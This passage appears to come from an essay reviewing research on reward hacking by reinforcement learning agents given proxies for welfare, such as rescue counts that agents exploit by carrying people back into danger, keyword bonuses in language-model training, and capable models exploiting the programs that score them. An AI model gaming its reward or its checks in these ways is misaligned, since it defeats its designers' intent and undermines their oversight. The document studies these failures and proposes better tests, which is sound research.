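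In Jiminy Cricket, the expert walkthroughs can serve as a baseline for harm. The expert finished *Deadline*, a murder mystery, with a harm total of 0, while CALM reached 4.52 after completing only 1.55% of the game, so none of CALM's harm was necessary. In *Zork II*, the expert's total was 37.60, so an agent that finished with 30 would have found a less harmful route. An agent that completes only part of a game should be compared with the expert at the same point in the story. An agent that stops immediately then gets no credit for avoiding harm, because the expert hasn't harmed anyone by that point either.

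## What the experiments show about welfare-maximizing agents

The experiments seem to support a quick argument against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. The argument is that agents given a utilitarian reward to maximize behaved badly, so an agent that maximizes welfare would too.

The argument runs together agents that had different rewards. It also treats a count of rescues as if it were welfare.

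### Which agents had a utilitarian reward

The clearest exploits come from agents whose rewards had little to do with anyone's welfare. The boat that went back and forth earned points for crossing arrows, and the agent in the bucket earned them for tomatoes that looked watered. The agent that put the vase back on the belt was rewarded for having taken it off. The text-game agents trained on the games' scores. Wu and Lin's cars rescued people, but their basic reward gave no points for it.

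A few agents had rewards that a utilitarian might endorse. Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley agents lost a point for each person harmed and learned to push a man in front of the trolley. This reduced the number of people harmed, so the agents were not exploiting the reward. The reckless car that earned 400 points per grandmother is a better example of bad behaviour, though nobody recorded what happened to its passengers. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' shared kitchen, the agent's reward included how well the next cook could expect to do, and the agent cleaned up after itself.

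Counting bad behaviour in papers labelled "consequentialist" would reveal little about welfare maximizers. Vishwanath and colleagues had to sort papers by moral theory even though most named none. Their consequentialist group includes the MACHIAVELLI study, whose agents trained mainly on game points. They put *Be Considerate*, the source of the kitchen experiment, in the group with no specified theory.

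The rewards a reinforcement learning agent adds up can stand for anything, so seeking the largest total does not make the agent utilitarian. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, uses the method to teach civility. The agent earns a point for taking litter it finds in its path to a bin and loses one for throwing it at someone. If the agent could also take litter out of the bin, it could earn the point repeatedly with the same piece. This exploit would come from rewarding a repeatable event, regardless of the moral theory behind the reward.

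### Proxy or theory

If an agent trained on rescues in the one-person world learns the loop, a defender of utilitarianism can reply that the loop is wrong by utilitarian standards. Ten rescues leave the person's welfare at −20 and a single rescue leaves it at −2, so a utilitarian prefers the single rescue. The defender can therefore blame the designer's choice to reward arrivals as a proxy for welfare, rather than utilitarianism itself.

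This reply works for every exploit that lowers welfare, so no such exploit can be a counterexample to utilitarianism as a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for telling which acts are right. It doesn't help with acts that raise welfare and still strike many people as wrong, such as pushing the man. Anyone who objects to pushing him is objecting to utilitarianism itself. Philosophers made that objection long before anyone trained an agent to push, and the gridworld adds nothing to it, because Ecoffet and Lehman set the scores that made pushing the best option.

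The critic can accept all this and answer that nobody can build the agent the defender imagines. Any real agent has to work from a sensor, a formula or a model of what people want. Each of these is a proxy for welfare, and almost certainly a hackable one in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. In practice, a machine built to maximize welfare would maximize a number we hope will track welfare.

Reward hacking is a serious but limited objection to utilitarianism as a *decision procedure* for machines, meaning a method for choosing what to do. A hackable proxy may do little damage in practice, and other moral theories need proxies too. For example, an agent that must never harm anyone needs a program that detects harm and works out who caused it, and the agent can exploit that program's mistakes.

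Penalizing harms and counting rescues may still lead to different failures. A reward made only of penalties can't exceed 0, and an agent can reach 0 by doing nothing, so this kind of reward is more likely to produce neglect. A count of rescues is limited only by the length of the episode, so an agent can exploit the same flaw many times, and invented rescues are more likely. Which is worse depends on how many people need help and how easily the agent can create victims.

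A defender of utilitarianism can also reply that utilitarians judge the decision to build an agent by its consequences, like any other decision. If agents that maximize counts do more harm than agents bound by rules, a utilitarian should favor the rules. The critic can therefore be right about these agents without utilitarianism being wrong. How often, and how badly, agents trained on proxies for welfare go wrong is still an empirical question.

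### Exploits that designers put in or leave out

The experiments are poorly suited to showing how welfare-maximizing agents behave in general, because the designer of each environment decides which exploits are possible. Leike and colleagues put a bucket in their garden environment that made every tomato look watered, and both of the learning algorithms they tested used it. Peschl and colleagues made people disappear once they were helped, so no agent could help anyone twice. An average over environments like these would mostly reflect the designers' choices.

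Because the grids are small, it is hard to tell whether rates would be higher or lower in larger worlds. On a small grid, an algorithm has a good chance of finding the best policy, so its behaviour shows what the reward favours. A larger world contains more ways to raise a count, but an agent is less likely to find any particular one.

The people in these worlds also have no inner lives. Each person is a pair of coordinates, and their "welfare" is a number the experimenter has defined. In the one-person world, the loop scores −20 and never being rescued scores −40, so the loop ranks higher. Suppose the experimenter decides that being carried back into a fire is terrifying and subtracts another 10 each time. The loop includes nine such trips, so it now scores −110, much worse than no rescue. An experiment can show that a count and a hidden score diverge, but it can't show that the hidden score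 measures welfare. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the developers' own moral judgments, and a hidden score can have the same fault.

### Grading with the training formula

Some studies have no score that is independent of the training reward. Rigley and colleagues graded their disaster drones partly with the formula that had trained one of them. In *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), the score and the reward overlap completely. An and Du trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to make utilitarian choices in dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the options are to kill him or refuse to. An and Du determined the utilitarian choice in each dilemma by prompting a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to reason like a utilitarian and pick an option. During training, the small model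 earned 3 points for making the same choice, lost 1 for making the other and lost 3 if its decision was unclear.

After 150 training steps on 119 dilemmas, the model's utilitarian score on 50 new dilemmas had risen from 0.207 to 0.964. Testing on new dilemmas is a fair way to check whether the model had learned something general, but Claude supplied the answers for both sets. It picked killing the wounded soldier as the utilitarian option, and a utilitarian could well disagree, given what happens in wars where soldiers kill the wounded. If Claude was wrong, the small model learned its mistake and scored higher for it. The dilemmas end with the choice, so they include no outcomes that could have revealed a mistake.

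To get the score of 0.964, An and Du calculate roughly what share of choices fit each of three moral theories, then apply a softmax function, which turns the three shares into numbers that add up to 1 and can magnify the differences between them. The score should therefore not be read as the share of utilitarian choices. The amount of magnification depends on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, the reported scores of 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology would correspond to a gap of about 42 percentage points between the shares. An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. This made no difference for the utilitarian model, which peaked at the last step, but the deontological model peaked halfway through, at 0.657, and then got worse.

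The reward included a bonus of 0.3 points for each word associated with the chosen theory, up to 2 points. An and Du capped the bonus so that a model couldn't benefit from using utilitarian vocabulary and then making the other choice. With the full bonus, a wrong choice earns −1 + 2 = 1, while a right choice without any keywords earns 3. An and Du anticipated this exploit and report no run without the cap. Even with the cap, a model can gain up to 2 points by adding the right words to its explanation, whatever its reasons for choosing an option.

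### Exploits that disappear during tuning

Designers may also find exploits and fix them before they publish. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Suppose an agent in a rescue experiment starts carrying victims back into the fire. Its designer might change the reward, retrain the agent and describe only the version that worked. Rigley and colleagues mention that they adjusted their rewards to stop drones from circling, but for most rescue rewards, a reader can't tell whether the designer made a similar repair. Booth and colleagues didn't study what researchers leave out of their papers, so it's unknown how often such repairs go unreported.

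In one experiment, thirty participants with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to design a reward and train an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because the best policy under that reward did worse than it should in at least one layout of the grid.

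One participant reasoned that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward gave 1 point for each step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, which reliably earns 0.3 points per step. If the agent sets out for food nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids, it has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of becoming thirsty before it arrives. It then can't eat, and it loses a point per step until it goes back and drinks.

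Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants set rewards by judging how good each situation was, and that this often led to mistakes because they didn't consider how the rewards would add up over time. A designer can easily arrive at a fixed reward per rescue in the same way, by assigning a positive number because a rescue is good without considering that the agent might collect it ten times.

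The layout of the grid mattered too. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 worked when the two were in opposite corners. Similarly, a rescue count might work on the map where its designer tested it and fail in a building where the safe cell is farther away. The designer might not notice, because Booth and colleagues found these failures by computing an approximately best policy for each reward, and an agent that a participant trained in an hour might never have found that policy.

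Participants also ended up with rewards that suited a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed the task after training on them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). An exploit rate measured with one algorithm and one discount factor may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with others.

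The study covers a single gridworld, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so its percentages may not apply to researchers who spend months on a reward. But it gives good reason not to assume that exploits are absent when none are reported. Repairing rewards before publication makes exploits look rare, and nobody knows how far environments built to demonstrate exploits offset this.

### A guarantee for the reward supplied

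A mathematical proof could avoid these problems with sampling. Rodríguez Soto gives one for combining an agent's ordinary task with an ethical reward. In the litter game, the agent's individual reward encourages it to reach its destination quickly, and the fastest way is to throw the litter aside. The method calculates a weight w for the ethical reward that gives ethical behaviour the highest total return. The table shows how the total return of three policies changes with the weight.

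| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 6 | Total, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws litter without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.50 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Obeys the rule against hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| Takes the litter to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

Taking the litter to the bin is best whenever w is above 7. Rodríguez Soto proves that such a weight exists in any finite environment that allows an ethical policy, defined as one that breaks no rule and earns the highest possible reward for good acts. The guarantee applies to optimal policies, so it is useful for simple learning methods that provably find them, but not for deep neural networks.

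The proof takes the ethical reward as given. Rodríguez Soto deliberately leaves open which moral theory to use and focuses on how to build it into an agent. An "ethical" policy is therefore one that does best by the rules and scores the designer supplied, and if the designer supplied a rescue count, the guarantee applies to that count.

The one-person world shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per move as its individual reward, to save its battery, and its ethical reward is 10 points for each arrival. A single rescue takes 2 moves, and ten rescues take 38, so the totals are

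- one rescue: −2 + 10w
- ten rescues: −38 + 100w

When the weight w is between 0.2 and 0.4, the best policy is to rescue the person once and leave them in safety, as intended. But the method selects a weight that makes the policy with the highest ethical return optimal, and that policy is the loop. It would therefore set w just above 0.4, and the theorem would guarantee that every optimal policy carries the person back into the fire nine times.

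Adding a rule against putting anyone in danger doesn't repair this, but it does reveal the problem. To obey the rule, the agent can make only one rescue, while the highest possible reward for good acts takes ten. No policy does both, so no policy counts as ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. A designer who checked this condition before training would know that something was wrong with the count. (Nobody has run the method on a rescue count. Both results follow from its definitions.)

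### What happens with more optimization

A count that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small environments, including grids from 2 by 2 to 14 by 14, branching trees, and worlds with random connections between up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy more and more strongly, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best policy for that proxy, and recorded the true reward at each stage.

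In 19.3% of the experiments, drawn from 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and then fell, counting even the smallest falls. This shows that Goodhart failures are common but not inevitable. The figure doesn't predict how often rescue counts will fail, because the errors in these proxies were random, while a rescue count has a specific flaw. Whether training makes things worse depends on whether the agent can exploit that flaw.

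Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it can't go any further in the same direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

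A plot of arrivals against welfare in the one-person world shows such a turn. The first rescue raises both and brings the agent to a corner of the plot. From there, the agent can raise arrivals further only by moving along an edge where welfare falls. A designer who watched only arrivals would still see steady improvement.

The geometry also suggests a way to stop training before the true reward can fall. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of change in the policy's frequencies drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. With a limit of 30 degrees, it stops when the gain falls to half its maximum. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training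 as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might start to fall.

If the limit is too low, the rule may provide no protection. For a rescue count, the designer would have to know how much the count can diverge from welfare across all policies, including those nobody has thought of. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgment or another measure of the true reward that takes a lot of effort to obtain. In a rescue task, that would mean checking how people fared in a sample of runs, which is useful even without the stopping rule.

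The researchers who tested nine misspecified proxies in four environments also found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. They call these changes *phase transitions* and point out that they make agents hard to monitor, since good results just below a threshold don't show that a drop is near. They proposed detecting abnormal policies directly and tested some basic detectors.

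A planning agent in the one-person world would go through two such changes. Suppose it looks a fixed number of steps ahead, goes for any reward it can see and otherwise stands still:

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Behaviour | Return | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never starts a rescue | 0 | −40 |
| 2 or 3 | Rescues the person once | 10 | −2 |
| 4 or more | Repeats the rescue | 100 | −20 |

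Carrying the person back and rescuing them again takes four steps, so an agent that looks three steps ahead won't do it. Agents that look two and three steps ahead would get identical, excellent test results, but an agent that looks four steps ahead would carry the person back and rescue them over and over.

Much more capable agents than these have exploited the programs that score them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes a June 2026 report on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. This makes it more plausible that a capable agent would find a way to exploit a rescue count without being shown how. But it isn't evidence about welfare rewards, because these programs check whether an agent has completed a technical task, not how anyone fares. To find out whether a proxy for welfare is more or less exploitable than other rewards,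 researchers would have to train similar agents on both and compare them.

### A better test

Such a comparison could start in a gridworld not much larger than the one-person world. It needs a hidden welfare score that covers each person throughout the episode, including anyone left out of the count. Since the experimenters must choose how to define welfare, they should publish results for several scores. One might record time in danger, another might add a penalty for being carried into danger, and a third might use the welfare of whoever fares worst.

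A test of whether agents create emergencies needs an agent that can move people into danger as well as out of it, bystanders who start out safe, and periods with no real emergency. The failure rate of rescues should vary around the threshold at which creating an emergency stops raising the agent's expected score. With 10 points for a rescue and a 50-point penalty for a death, that threshold is one in six. If agents create emergencies at a failure rate of 5% but not at 30%, expected score is a good guide to what they learn. If they never create any, something about how they learn prevents it, and it would be worth identifying.

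In this one environment, the experimenters would train agents on several rewards:

- a payment for every arrival in safety
- a payment for each person's first arrival only
- a payment for each arrival and an equal charge for each return to danger
- a penalty for every harm
- a penalty only for harms the agent causes
- the hidden welfare score itself

Training agents on the welfare score, which is possible only in a simulation, would test the defender's claim against the critic's. If agents trained on a rescue count learn to loop and agents trained on the welfare score don't, the proxy is at fault. If both groups do badly by the welfare score, the learning algorithm is more likely the cause. If the agents trained on welfare score well in ways that observers find wrong, the dispute is about the theory or the score chosen to represent it. Training agents with penalties only for the harms they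 cause would show whether a rule-based reward avoids these failures or leads to neglect instead.

Experimenters should test every reward under increasing optimization, with longer training, larger networks and planning further ahead, and record the count and the welfare score at each level. The results of Booth and colleagues are a reason to use several algorithms and discount factors, and to vary the distance between danger and safety. If either the count or the welfare score changes sharply between two levels, experimenters should test more levels in between.

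Finally, the experimenters should define each exploit before training starts and publish how often it occurs. For instance, they could define a created emergency as any case in which the agent moves a safe person into danger and later collects a reward for rescuing them. The number of runs matters most when none of them shows an exploit. After 20 such independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and it takes about 300 runs without an exploit to lower that limit to 1%. The experimenters should also publish every reward the designers tried and abandoned, along with the behaviour that made them abandon it.
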